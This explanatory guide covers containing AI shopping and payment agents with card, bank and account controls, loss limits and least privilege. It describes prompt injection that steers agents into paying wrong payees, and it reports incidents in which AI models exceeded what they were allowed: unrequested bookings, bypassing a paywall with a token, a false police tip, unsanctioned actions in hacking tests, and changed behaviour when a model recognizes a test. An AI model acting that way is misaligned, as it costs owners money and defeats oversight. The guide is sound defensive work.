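# Using bank and payment-network controls to contain AI agents

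## How payments move and why agents need outside limits

Payment controls are limits that banks, card companies and finance departments place on people who spend someone else's money. A parent gives a teenager a card with a $50 weekly limit. A company lets its bookkeeper prepare a wire transfer but requires a second employee to release it. By late 2026, AI agents were also spending money under these controls. These agents are programs that run on a language model, carry out tasks for an owner and can pay for things along the way.

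An owner can tell an agent what it may spend, and can also arrange for a bank or card company to decline payments the owner would not approve. The second approach limits the damage without relying on the agent to behave well. How well it works depends on the stage at which a payment can be refused, which differs a lot between cards, bank debits and transfers.

### A card purchase

Suppose an agent buys a $120 desk lamp from an online shop with its owner's card. The owner is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank or company that provides the card and approves or declines its use. Between merchant and issuer sits a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries the messages. (The merchant also has a bank of its own, which collects the money for it.)

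When the agent submits the card number at checkout, the shop sends a request for $120 across the network to the issuer. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a guide for businesses that create cards through the payments company, describes what happens next on those cards. Stripe checks that the balance behind the card covers the amount, that the card is active, and that its spending controls allow the purchase. If any check fails, Stripe declines the request immediately. If they all pass, the business that created the card can have its own server make the final decision within two seconds. The issuer's approval, which comes before any money moves, is called the authorization.

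The shop has not been paid yet. Stripe deducts the $120 from the available balance and holds it in reserve until the shop claims it. Claiming the money is called capture, and many shops wait to do it until they ship the goods. The issuer's money then moves through the network to the shop's bank, which is called settlement. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to cards for AI agents, a purchase usually settles within one or two days of the authorization. If the shop never captures the payment, the hold eventually lapses and the money becomes available again.

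A spending limit has to work at authorization, because the issuer has no chance to decline the charge at capture. Stripe tells card-issuing businesses that captures on previously approved authorizations "always succeed", and a merchant can capture more than the authorized amount, as a restaurant does when it adds a tip. If the merchant sends a second authorization request instead, as a hotel can when it adds room service to a bill, the issuer can decide again.

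### A pull and a push

The lamp was bought with a pull payment, which the payee starts by drawing money from the payer's account or card. In the United States, most pulls from bank accounts travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for batch bank transfers. These pulls look like card purchases to the payer, but they work differently.

Suppose the agent signs its owner up to pay the electricity bill from a checking account and enters the routing and account numbers in the utility's form. The utility now has permission to debit the account. Each month it puts a debit for the bill, perhaps $90, into a file with thousands of others and sends the file to its bank. That bank passes the file to an ACH operator, either the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, a private company, which sorts the entries and delivers each one to the payer's bank. The owner's bank takes $90 out of the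 account, and the two banks settle, typically by the next business day.

This sequence has no step like a card authorization. The owner's bank pays the $90 without asking the owner, as it does any debit that arrives, unless the owner has arranged otherwise or the account is closed or short of money. The bank can return a debit afterwards, and the owner can dispute one, within the time limits in the loss rules. The agent's part ended when it filled in the form, so only the owner's bank or the utility can stop the debit, and revoking the agent's access later has no effect on it.

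In a push payment, by contrast, the payer starts the transfer by sending money out. An agent that can use its owner's online banking enters a recipient and an amount and confirms. The bank checks the login, the balance and its own transfer limits, then takes the money from the account and sends it over a payment rail, meaning any system that carries payments. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant transfer service, the recipient's bank credits the money within seconds. Wire transfers follow much the same steps and tend to carry larger sums. ACH also carries push payments, including much of the country's payroll, but in batches.

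With a push payment, the bank makes all of its checks before the money leaves, so that is a good point to apply a limit. The limit needs to work, because an instant transfer or a wire is generally final on arrival, and recovery depends largely on the recipient returning the money. The checks also depend on who appears to be making the request. An agent using the owner's full login looks like the owner to the bank, which is one problem with sharing a login, apart from any restrictions in the bank's terms.

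A limit on one rail may therefore not apply to another. A $200 cap on a card, for example, does not limit ACH debits or wires from the checking account linked to the card.

### Agents that can pay

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that runs on one or more large language models, holds assets or payment credentials over time, deals with outside systems, and plans and executes transactions without a person approving each one. It also grades autonomy in four levels. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2 it acts within a policy, with periodic human review. At Level 3 people set only high-level goals and constraints.

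The personal agents on sale in December 2026 span these levels. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which come with a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. How much a Dot can do depends on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta says its rival agent, Muse, needs separate approval for every purchase, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

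People are already spending a good deal of money through Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping is its most common use and that the average purchase exceeds $200. Demand in the first week was high enough that Meta had Stripe raise credit limits, though Zuckerberg did not say by how much. The episode is a small warning against relying on limits that a provider sets and can raise for its own reasons.

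Many of these agents pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, put the number at about 200 in October, including Muse and the startup Instinct's agent; OpenAI was not yet using Link for agent purchases. An agent on Link submits what Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* calls a spend request, for a specific amount at a specific seller. Once the customer approves it, Link returns a single-use payment credential, and the agent never sees the customer's real card or bank number. Link requires biometric approval for each purchase, rather than a password, to ensure that a human approves it.

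Businesses have gone further toward Level 2. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as companies giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. A person creates a Mercury agent card, and the agent then completes purchases without anyone approving each one. Mercury was partly catching up with its customers. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, is quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* as saying, "People have already been manually issuing our virtual cards to agents."

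### How an agent goes wrong

A language model reads its owner's request, its developer's rules and the contents of any web page it opens as one long run of text. Developers train models to give the owner's words more weight than a stranger's, and this mostly works, but no hard barrier separates the two. When it fails, an agent wrongly follows text in a web page, email or tool result as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, a line in a product listing might tell any AI reading it to add an expensive warranty to the order. A good model usually ignores such a line, but an agent that can pay by card and reads thousands of pages a month needs to ignore it every time. Mao and colleagues treat this as a failure that spreads across layers, because misreading text leads to an unauthorized transaction, and some transactions cannot be reversed.

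Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Meta employees told the company that Muse had taken actions they did not request and had given them made-up information, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Meta's promise of an approval for each purchase, since a booking can be made without a payment, but an approval step at checkout covers only part of what an agent does on its owner's behalf.

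A compromised agent is an AI agent acting against its owner's wishes, whether because of an attacker's influence, an error or goals of its own. Security specialists usually use "compromised" only when there is an intruder. The wider sense suits payments better because an issuer can't tell which of the three causes produced a request for $640, and the owner loses $640 in any case.

### "Spend no more than $200"

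The obvious precaution is to write the limit into the agent's instructions. If an owner types "spend no more than $200," the agent will very probably comply.

That sentence is part of the text the model reads. It makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but everything else in the input also affects what the model does, including any injected text. It can also fail without an attack. The agent may leave out shipping, mistake a price in pounds for one in dollars, or apply the limit to each of four orders when the owner meant it to cover all four together. In a long task, the agent may lose the sentence when it condenses its earlier notes. No other party checks the limit, so if the model gets it wrong, the payment goes ahead.

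An issuer keeps a card's spending limits in its own records. In one example from Stripe's guide for agents, a card has limits of $100 per authorization and $1,000 per month. When a merchant sends a request over the network, Stripe compares the merchant's amount with those limits and declines the request if the amount is too high. The agent's reasons don't affect the decision, so Stripe declines an over-limit charge whether an attacker persuaded the agent to make it or the agent misplaced a decimal point.

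This holds only while the agent cannot change the limit. Anyone with the secret key to a Stripe account can raise or remove a card's limit, and Stripe also offers a connection that lets a business have an agent create cards. These features are reasonable for a finance team, but if a business gives the same key to its shopping agent, a $100 limit becomes an instruction that the agent can override by editing the setting. The business can avoid this by keeping the key with a person or a separate system that the agent cannot reach. Mercury builds this protection into its cards, and PYMNTS reports that an agent using one cannot raise its own limit.

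A card's limit also doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. The issuer typically learns only the merchant, the merchant's category and the total, so it can't tell that the owner wanted a lamp and the agent bought $180 of candles in the same shop. The limit caps how much such a mistake can cost, but the instruction is still worth writing carefully because it is usually the only place where the owner can specify which lamp to buy.

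### What the bookkeepers knew

The idea of protecting a computer system the way a firm protects its cash dates from 1987, when David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial security policies. Military rules were mainly meant to keep secrets from leaking, while businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. Clark and Wilson based a formal security model on two practices that bookkeepers had long used to guard against both fraud and error.

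One habit is the fixed procedure, which Clark and Wilson called a well-formed transaction. A clerk may alter the ledger only through steps that keep the books consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, every entry needs a matching entry elsewhere, so a lone alteration shows up when the books fail to balance. The other habit is separation of duties. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, four different people authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice, and authorize the payment. Several of them would have to conspire to get the firm to pay for goods that never came.

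In the model, protected data can change only through procedures that someone has certified as sound. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. It treats outside input as untrusted, and a procedure must validate or reject it. Only a person with the power to certify may edit the list, and that person may not run the procedures. That October, a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts discussed the paper and, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, laid "a foundation for further progress" toward a model of information integrity.

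Much of the Clark-Wilson model applies to an agent with a card. The card balance is the protected data, the issuer's authorization check is the procedure, and the agent is a user with one line on the list. Web pages are untrusted input. The rule about who may edit the list also keeps the Stripe key away from the shopping agent. Clark and Wilson expected somebody to certify each procedure, and nobody can yet certify a language model that way. That is a good reason to limit the agent to the user's role and leave the procedure to ordinary software.

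Separation of duties works among employees because two of them seldom conspire. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same false invoice can make the same mistake without conspiring, so a person, or at least a system that consults different records, should do the second check.

Banks, issuers and finance departments offer five families of control that apply these habits, each at a different point in a payment's route.

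- With a capped card, the issuer declines any purchase above a set amount, or at the wrong kind of merchant, on a card that the owner keeps for the agent alone.
- Account blocks have the bank return ACH pulls, or refuse certain outgoing transfers, before they can empty the account.
- Delegated access gives the agent its own restricted login at the bank, under which it might, for instance, prepare a payment that only a person can release.
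- OAuth scopes are labels on an access token, the credential an agent presents when it acts in its owner's account at some other service, and they tell that service which kinds of action to permit.
- Expense rules are a company's own requirements, such as a receipt, a stated purpose or a manager's approval, which its finance software applies before or after the agent spends.

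## Setting a loss limit and judging a control

Before choosing among these controls, an owner has to decide how much money the agent could lose without doing lasting damage. This loss limit determines how strict the controls have to be. An owner who could absorb a $2,000 loss might give the agent a capped card and read the statement once a month, but one who relies on that $2,000 for rent needs a lower cap or has to approve every purchase.

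Suppose a small firm has $250,000 in its operating account, the checking account it uses to pay wages, rent and suppliers. Its agent buys supplies with a card, spending up to $200 a purchase and $2,000 a month. It also prepares 30 supplier payments a month, worth $40,000 in total.

A useful loss limit is the most the firm could lose this week and still pay everyone on time. The firm's whole balance is too high a limit, because it already owes most of that money. If the owner sets the limit at $10,000, they then have to compare it with the worst-case loss, which is the most money a compromised agent could move before the controls or a person stop it.

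For the card, a cap on the amount is mostly enough to limit the loss. Supplier payments are harder to limit because they normally total $40,000 a month, so a $10,000 monthly cap would block three quarters of them by value. An amount cap can't bring the possible loss below what the agent legitimately needs to pay in the same period without blocking some of those payments. To reduce the possible loss further, the firm has to restrict whom the agent can pay, have a person release the payments, or set the cap over shorter periods and notice trouble sooner.

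### Error, steering and overreach

Agents lose money in three ways that test different controls.

An erring agent makes a mistake that nobody tricked it into. For example, it might order the same toner twice because the confirmation page loaded slowly, or read an invoice for $1,150.00 as $115,000. The payee is usually a real business that will often refund the money. Protection against errors depends mainly on limits on the amount and number of payments, and on any check that compares a payment with its invoice or order. A list of approved suppliers helps little when the agent overpays one of them.

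A steered agent follows planted text, so an outsider now influences who gets paid. The outsider may also know roughly what the usual limits on agent cards are. The owner should therefore assume that every payment will be under the per-purchase limit, which makes the running total and the list of permitted payees more important. The firm's supplier payments are the obvious target. An email announcing a supplier's new bank details could redirect a payment that looks correct in every other respect, so a person should confirm the change by calling a number the firm already had.

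An overreaching agent uses every credential it can reach, such as a second card saved in the browser or a password in a shared document. It may do this because an attacker has taken it over or because it is pursuing its task too single-mindedly. A cap on the agent's own card does not limit spending on a second card, so containing the agent depends on whether the firm kept other credentials away from it and put a limit on every rail. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, also assumes that an agent may itself be an attacker.

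### How often agents go wrong

It takes little proof to show that agents make errors. The evidence on whether attackers can steer them improved a lot during 2026, and most of it suggests that models are getting safer. The newest detailed figures come from Anthropic, which tests its models with planted text (prompt injection) and publishes the results in system cards, long reports on each model's abilities and risks. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, a model from July, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 followed in September and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

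These are good results, and an owner choosing a model should look for them, but they leave a risk that matters when the agent can spend money. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% bound, if the test scenarios resemble the ones real attackers will choose. Small risks also add up. If ten attackers a year each made 15 attempts on the firm's agent, and each attacker independently had a 2% chance of succeeding within those attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

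An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat drew its figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Newer models are far more resistant, but an owner shouldn't assume that a result from a coding tool holds for an agent that clicks through shops. The Decoder's account of Opus 5 likewise concerns Anthropic's own software. A firm that builds a purchasing agent on a cheaper model needs figures for that model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has improved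 too.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 and linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These transcripts come from a general audit of behavior, so they don't show that the prompt-injection rates are wrong. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior.

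The evidence on overreach consists of incidents, and nobody has a rate that an owner could use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases a model exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form. In others it worked around a restriction, such as one on data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

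A case that became public later in October began with an ordinary task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) relays reports from Axios and the Guardian that Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project. Without being asked, the model requested an access token from an old version of a state website and retrieved vote counts that the state normally charges for. No attacker was involved; the model was doing legitimate work, and a credential that would help was available.

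In July, during a cybersecurity exercise mistakenly connected to the live internet, Mythos 5 tried to obtain funds to pay for a phone number, according to Android Authority. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity incidents in September and identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

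In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off and the task was to break into a simulated network, so this roughly one-in-five rate is not a good estimate for an agent that buys supplies. Newer models also seem to overreach less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its boundaries or take steps that are hard to reverse.

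Better models make losses rarer but do much less to reduce the maximum loss, which depends on the credentials the agent can reach and the limits on them. The firm should plan for a compromise at some point, even with a good model.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

More than fifty years ago, computer scientists worked out what makes a control trustworthy. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Some users might be hostile and write programs to read files they weren't cleared for. Anderson proposed that the system compare every attempt to use data with a record of who may use what, and refuse any attempt the record didn't allow. He called this a reference monitor.

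Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking: the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, every attempt must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

An issuer's check on a card nearly meets these requirements for that card. The agent can't alter the issuer's records unless somebody gives it access to the settings, and every purchase that needs authorization goes through the check. The rule is also simple enough that the owner can test it by trying a $201 purchase and seeing whether the issuer declines it. The check fails the second requirement for the firm's money as a whole, because ACH debits and transfers never reach the card's issuer.

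Some businesses might prefer to have a second language model review the first one's payments. It could catch a strange purchase that a fixed limit would allow, but it fails Anderson's third requirement, so it works better alongside a fixed limit than in place of one.

MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. One of its design principles is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the access needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this principle primarily because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an AI agent that may go wrong even when no one is attacking it.

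The firm's agent needs a card number to buy supplies, but not the power to create cards or raise their limits. To prepare supplier payments, it needs the invoices and a list of suppliers, but not the power to release payments or add suppliers. The firm could also use separate agents for shopping and preparing payments, each with its own credentials, so that text planted on a shop's website never reaches an agent with access to the bank. This takes little effort, but it fails if both agents can read a mailbox that receives login codes.

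Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access by default and list what it permits. One of the October incidents shows how a list of prohibitions can miss a harmful action. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, sign in, open accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the instructions "did not rule out form submissions."

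An owner who lists forbidden suppliers will have the same trouble, because the list can't include a payee that nobody has thought of. A list of permitted suppliers avoids this, but some purchases will be declined and someone has to keep the list current. Those drawbacks matter because of another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a protection must be easy enough for people to use routinely. A firm that has to sort out a declined payment every morning will soon loosen the limits.

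### Six questions for any control

These principles lead to six questions an owner can ask a bank, a card provider or a software vendor. The table applies the questions to two versions of the same $200 limit.

| Question | "Spend no more than $200" in the agent's instructions | A $200 purchase limit on the agent's card |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | The model that is doing the spending | The card's issuer |
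| Does every payment pass through it? | Only if the model applies the rule each time | Every authorization on that card, but no other card or rail |
| Can the agent change it? | In effect, yes, because other text can outweigh it | Only if it can reach the card's settings |
| Does it limit amount, number, payee or purpose? | Any of these, including purpose | Amount; other card settings may limit the total or the type of merchant |
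| How fast can the owner revoke the agent's access? | As fast as the agent obeys an order to stop | As soon as the issuer deactivates the card, for new authorizations |
| Is the payment reversible? | That depends on the rail | Sometimes, through a refund or a dispute |

The enforcer should be a party that the agent can't influence and that has a reason to keep the limit in place. The owner should find out who else can change the limit and ask to be notified whenever someone does. If the agent reads the owner's email, the notice should also go somewhere else, such as a phone.

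The owner has to start from the agent's credentials to find out whether every payment passes through a control. Mao and colleagues examined pairs of layers in an agent system, such as its tools and its custody of money, to see whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defenses. They identified 12 routes of attack, some still speculative. An owner can do a smaller version by listing every login, card, account number and access token the agent can reach, then writing down which payments each one makes possible and which control covers each payment. If a payment has no control, the owner needs to add one or remove the credential.

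The kind of limit should match the kind of compromise. Ten $200 purchases use up the firm's monthly card limit, so a cap on the number of purchases would add little against a steered agent that spends the full $200 every time, but it would help with an erring agent that repeats a $15 order all night. The firm itself has to check what each purchase was for, using its orders and receipts, because the issuer can't see what the agent bought.

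Fast revocation helps only after someone notices a problem. Fraud software may detect it first, but it is weaker at catching compromised agents, meaning legitimate ones that someone has manipulated or taken over. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) added simulated agents to a synthetic set of financial transactions and tested a detector that combined spending patterns with each agent's identity, spending limit and permitted scope. The detector caught every payment outside an agent's permitted scope and 99.73% of cases in which one agent impersonated another, but 72.27% of cases involving compromised agents.

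The difference makes sense because a payment outside the permitted scope breaks a fixed rule, while a manipulated agent has the right identity and may stay within its limits. Detection could be easier or harder with real payments than with simulated ones. Still, an owner who relies on a detector like this one should expect it to miss a substantial share of compromises and should also have a person read the transactions at set times.

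Controls should be strictest on the payments that are hardest to reverse. A firm has little chance of recovering money sent by instant transfer or wire, so these payments should have lower limits and more human attention than card payments. The owner shouldn't subtract hoped-for refunds from the worst-case loss, because refunds can take weeks and the firm may need the money for wages before then.

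### Adding up the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is a sum with one term for each route by which the agent could pay. Two cards are two routes, even on the same network. For each route, the owner needs three figures:

- M is the money the route can reach, including any overdraft or credit.
- C is the limit per period, such as $2,000 a month.
- k is the number of periods that the compromise touches before someone stops it.

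The sum is then:

**worst-case loss = sum over all routes of min(M, k × C)**

The formula takes the smaller of the money available, M, and the amount the limit allows through. A route without a limit contributes all of M.

It is easy to underestimate k. If the card's limit resets on the first of each month, an agent compromised on November 30 could spend $2,000 that day and another $2,000 on December 1. An owner who stopped it on December 2 could have lost $4,000 in two days under a $2,000 limit. For limits that reset on a fixed date, a safe value for k is the number of periods the compromise might last, rounded up, plus one.

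Slow detection makes this worse. Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. If the firm took two months to notice a compromised card, it could lose three monthly limits, or $6,000. A weekly limit of $500 would allow about the same spending over a year. A two-day compromise could then cost at most $1,000, but the issuer would decline a third $200 purchase in a busy week.

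If the firm gave the agent its full online banking login, losses through bank transfers could reach $250,000, and only the bank's own transfer limits could prevent that. The card limit would then hardly affect the total possible loss.

If the agent can only prepare payments, the loss depends on how carefully a person checks them before release. The owner should work out the sum twice, first assuming that the reviewer compares every payee and amount with the firm's own records, then assuming that the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen. In the first case, the reviewer might catch every bad payment, which makes this term zero. In the second, a normal month's $40,000 could go to the wrong accounts, four times the firm's loss limit, and the figure could be higher without a cap on the batch. The difference between the two sums shows how much the firm relies on one person's attention.

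The real loss can be higher or lower than a simple total. Routes that draw on the same bank account can't together take more than its balance, any overdraft, and whatever customers pay in before someone stops the agent. A merchant can capture more than the issuer authorized, so the card's term in the total needs a margin. ACH pulls need a longer period than the agent's access, because a company with the firm's account number can keep drawing money after the firm shuts the agent off.

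The firm can finish adding up its worst-case loss only after it has put a limit on each route. Until then, that loss includes the entire $250,000 in the operating account.

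## Issuing a virtual card with a spending cap

The card is the easiest of the firm's payment routes to limit. A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. An issuer can create one in seconds, so the owner can give the agent a number that nobody else uses and cancel it later without affecting anyone else's purchases. Many companies sell virtual cards with similar settings. Stripe documents its own in more detail than most, including when a spending limit can be exceeded.

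### One card per agent or per task

An agent should at least have a card of its own. If it shares one with the office manager, the statement won't show who bought what, and the firm can't stop the agent's spending without stopping the manager's.

A business can restrict an agent further by issuing a separate card for each task. Stripe lets the business attach notes to a card, such as the agent's name and an order number, and sends them back with every purchase request. Someone can then quickly spot a charge on the card for order 8821 that doesn't match the order.

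The limits on separate cards add up, so twenty cards capped at $200 each allow $4,000 of spending in total. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* explains that a business can also set a limit on the cardholder, the person or company in whose name it issues the cards. Stripe applies that limit to the combined spending on all of the cardholder's cards. The firm could keep one cardholder record for its agent, limit it to $2,000 a month, and create as many cards under it as the work needs.

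Stripe also carries a card's limits over to its replacement, so an agent that reports its card lost doesn't get another $2,000 to spend. A new card that isn't a replacement starts with no spending history, which is one more reason to let only a person create cards and cardholders.

### Single-use or recurring

Stripe can cancel a virtual card automatically after a set number of payments, and setting that number to one makes the card single-use. If the shop later leaks the card number, or the agent orders again by mistake, Stripe declines the next payment request.

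Many shops test a card by requesting $1 or less that they never collect, so Stripe has to decide what counts as a payment. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* says that such a test counts only if the shop captures the money, and that a declined purchase doesn't count. *Single-Use Cards* describes a similar rule at the consumer card company Privacy, which closes the card after a successful first authorization of more than $1.

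Single-use cards sometimes block legitimate purchases. A shop may split one order into two charges, or run a test charge that takes the total over the card's budget. Spendesk's *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* recommends a slightly higher budget to cover test charges. For split orders, a Stripe customer can allow two or three payments instead of one.

A single-use card still needs a cap, because a single payment can be large. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* recommends a lifetime limit over a daily or monthly one, because a limit that resets allows more spending if somebody unlocks the card.

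The firm buys toner and paper from the same few shops all year, so a recurring card suits those purchases. The firm could use single-use cards at shops the agent hasn't bought from before, because it knows least about who will end up with the card number there.

### The cap per purchase and per period

A new Stripe card has a limit of $500 a day if the business doesn't set one. Over a 30-day month, that allows $15,000 of spending, more than the $10,000 the firm has decided it can lose.

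Stripe applies this default only when a card has no other limit. If the firm sets only a $2,000 monthly limit, the agent can spend all of it in one purchase. The card needs both a $200 limit per authorization and a $2,000 limit per month. Where limits overlap, Stripe applies the strictest. Stripe also declines any single authorization above $10,000, but that limit is too high to help a small firm. The firm can't change it, though Stripe's support staff can remove it.

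A business can also leave a gap in its spending limits by accident. If it ties a limit to certain kinds of merchant, Stripe counts only the spending at those merchants. A card whose only limit is $40 a week on fast food has no weekly limit on anything else, so at least one limit should cover every kind of merchant.

Stripe's limit periods start at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, so an agent with a monthly limit could spend two months' limits in one evening, before and after the reset. *Velocity controls*, a guide from Cross River, a US bank that issues cards through partner companies, describes daily and weekly limits that count the previous 24 hours or seven days. These rolling limits don't reset, so an agent compromised for less than the period can spend at most one limit. Cross River can also cap the number of purchases.

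Cross River designed these limits partly for people budgeting their own spending, so cardholders can change them in an app. An agent with the app's login could change them too. The firm should keep that login to itself. It should also ask for a second set of limits on the account that the issuer or its partner controls, since a purchase has to pass both sets.

### Where the agent may shop

Every merchant that takes cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its type of business. A business can give Stripe a list of categories to block or a list to allow. If it gives a list to allow, Stripe declines purchases in all other categories. For example, the business might allow only office-supply and computer shops. It can restrict countries in the same way, and if all its suppliers are American, it loses nothing by allowing only US merchants.

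A merchant category covers thousands of merchants, though, so a manipulated agent could still pay a dishonest merchant in an allowed category. Limiting the card to a list of named merchants is stricter. Stripe offers this control only to businesses it admits to a private preview.

Other Stripe customers can do much the same with the blocking rules in Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules*, which come with its fraud tool, Radar. The firm could block any purchase whose merchant ID, assigned by the card network, isn't on its list. Visa and Mastercard can give the same shop different IDs, so a firm with cards on both networks needs to list both. A rule can also compare the merchant with a note on the card, so one rule can cover many cards that each serve a single supplier. Some other issuers, including Fluz, sell merchant-locked cards, which work at only one merchant.

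None of these lists restricts what the agent buys there, because the category code describes the seller, not the goods. If an office-supply shop also sells gift cards, the issuer will approve $200 of gift cards as readily as $200 of toner. The gift cards are riskier for the firm, because anyone with a card's number can often spend its balance, while toner is delivered to the firm's own address. Goods that are easy to resell raise the same problem, especially on a large marketplace that may appear to the issuer as a single merchant.

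Card networks can identify some purchases of prepaid and gift cards. Visa's public rulebook (2024) treats the sale of a prepaid card as a retail purchase but requires an indicator in the transaction record. The firm can ask whether its issuer can decline purchases with that indicator. The sale of a shop's own gift card may not carry the indicator, so the firm should also look for suppliers whose business accounts let it switch gift cards off, and should collect an itemized receipt for each order.

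### Expiry and cancellation

A card's expiry date may not end an agent's spending on Stripe, which allows recurring charges, such as a software subscription, on expired cards until the business cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder. The firm's software should therefore cancel a task's card when the order closes, and a person should check occasionally that it did. Spendesk's single-use cards expire sooner if unused, 15 days after someone opens the card details.

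### A live check by the owner's server

A fixed limit can't take the agent's task into account, but the firm's server can when Stripe sends it a charge for final approval. Suppose the firm has ordered $99 of supplies from Acme. Stripe's request includes the merchant's name, category and location, the amount, and the notes on the card. The server can look up the order and decline a charge from a different seller, or one for much more than $99. It can also count recent purchases and decline further ones if there is a sudden burst.

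If the server doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the business has chosen, which should be "decline" for an agent's card. If the business never connects a server, Stripe approves any purchase within the fixed limits.

Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* also describes Autopilot, a fallback that approves or declines purchases by preset rules when the server fails. Autopilot is useful for a company whose drivers are waiting at a fuel pump, but with an agent it can hide a broken check because purchases keep going through as usual. Stripe warns businesses not to use approvals to judge whether the connection is working, so the firm should set an alert for the error and timeout codes instead.

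Two seconds is too short for a person to decide on a purchase. Stripe's rules have a "block and challenge" option that gives the cardholder more time. Stripe declines the purchase and texts the cardholder, who can confirm it and let a second attempt through. The text has to go to a phone whose messages the agent can't read. One confirmation may cover a later purchase too. In an example from Stripe, a cardholder confirms a $90 purchase, and a $110 purchase then passes a rule that would otherwise have challenged anything over $100. A limit that must hold in every case therefore needs a rule that blocks the purchase without offering a challenge.

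The agent must not be able to edit the server's code, and preferably should not be able to edit the list of orders either. The server checks purchases against that list, so a steered agent that can write orders can add a bad one and then make a purchase that matches it.

### How $2,000 becomes $2,300

None of these controls applies when a merchant captures a payment. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, Stripe doesn't check at that point whether the card is still active. Merchants normally capture within 24 hours of authorization, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days, so charges can keep arriving for up to a month after the firm cancels the card.

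A merchant can also claim more than the issuer approved, which is called over-capture. Restaurant tips are one ordinary cause. An online grocer may replace an item with a more expensive one, and Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment* (2026), a guide for merchants, also mentions incidentals, such as a hotel guest's extras. Visa's rulebook limits how far each type of merchant can exceed the approved amount.

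| Type of merchant | Most it may add to the approved amount |
|---|---|
| Taxis, restaurants, bars, fast food, beauty and barber shops, spas | 20% |
| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% |
| Vehicle rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater |
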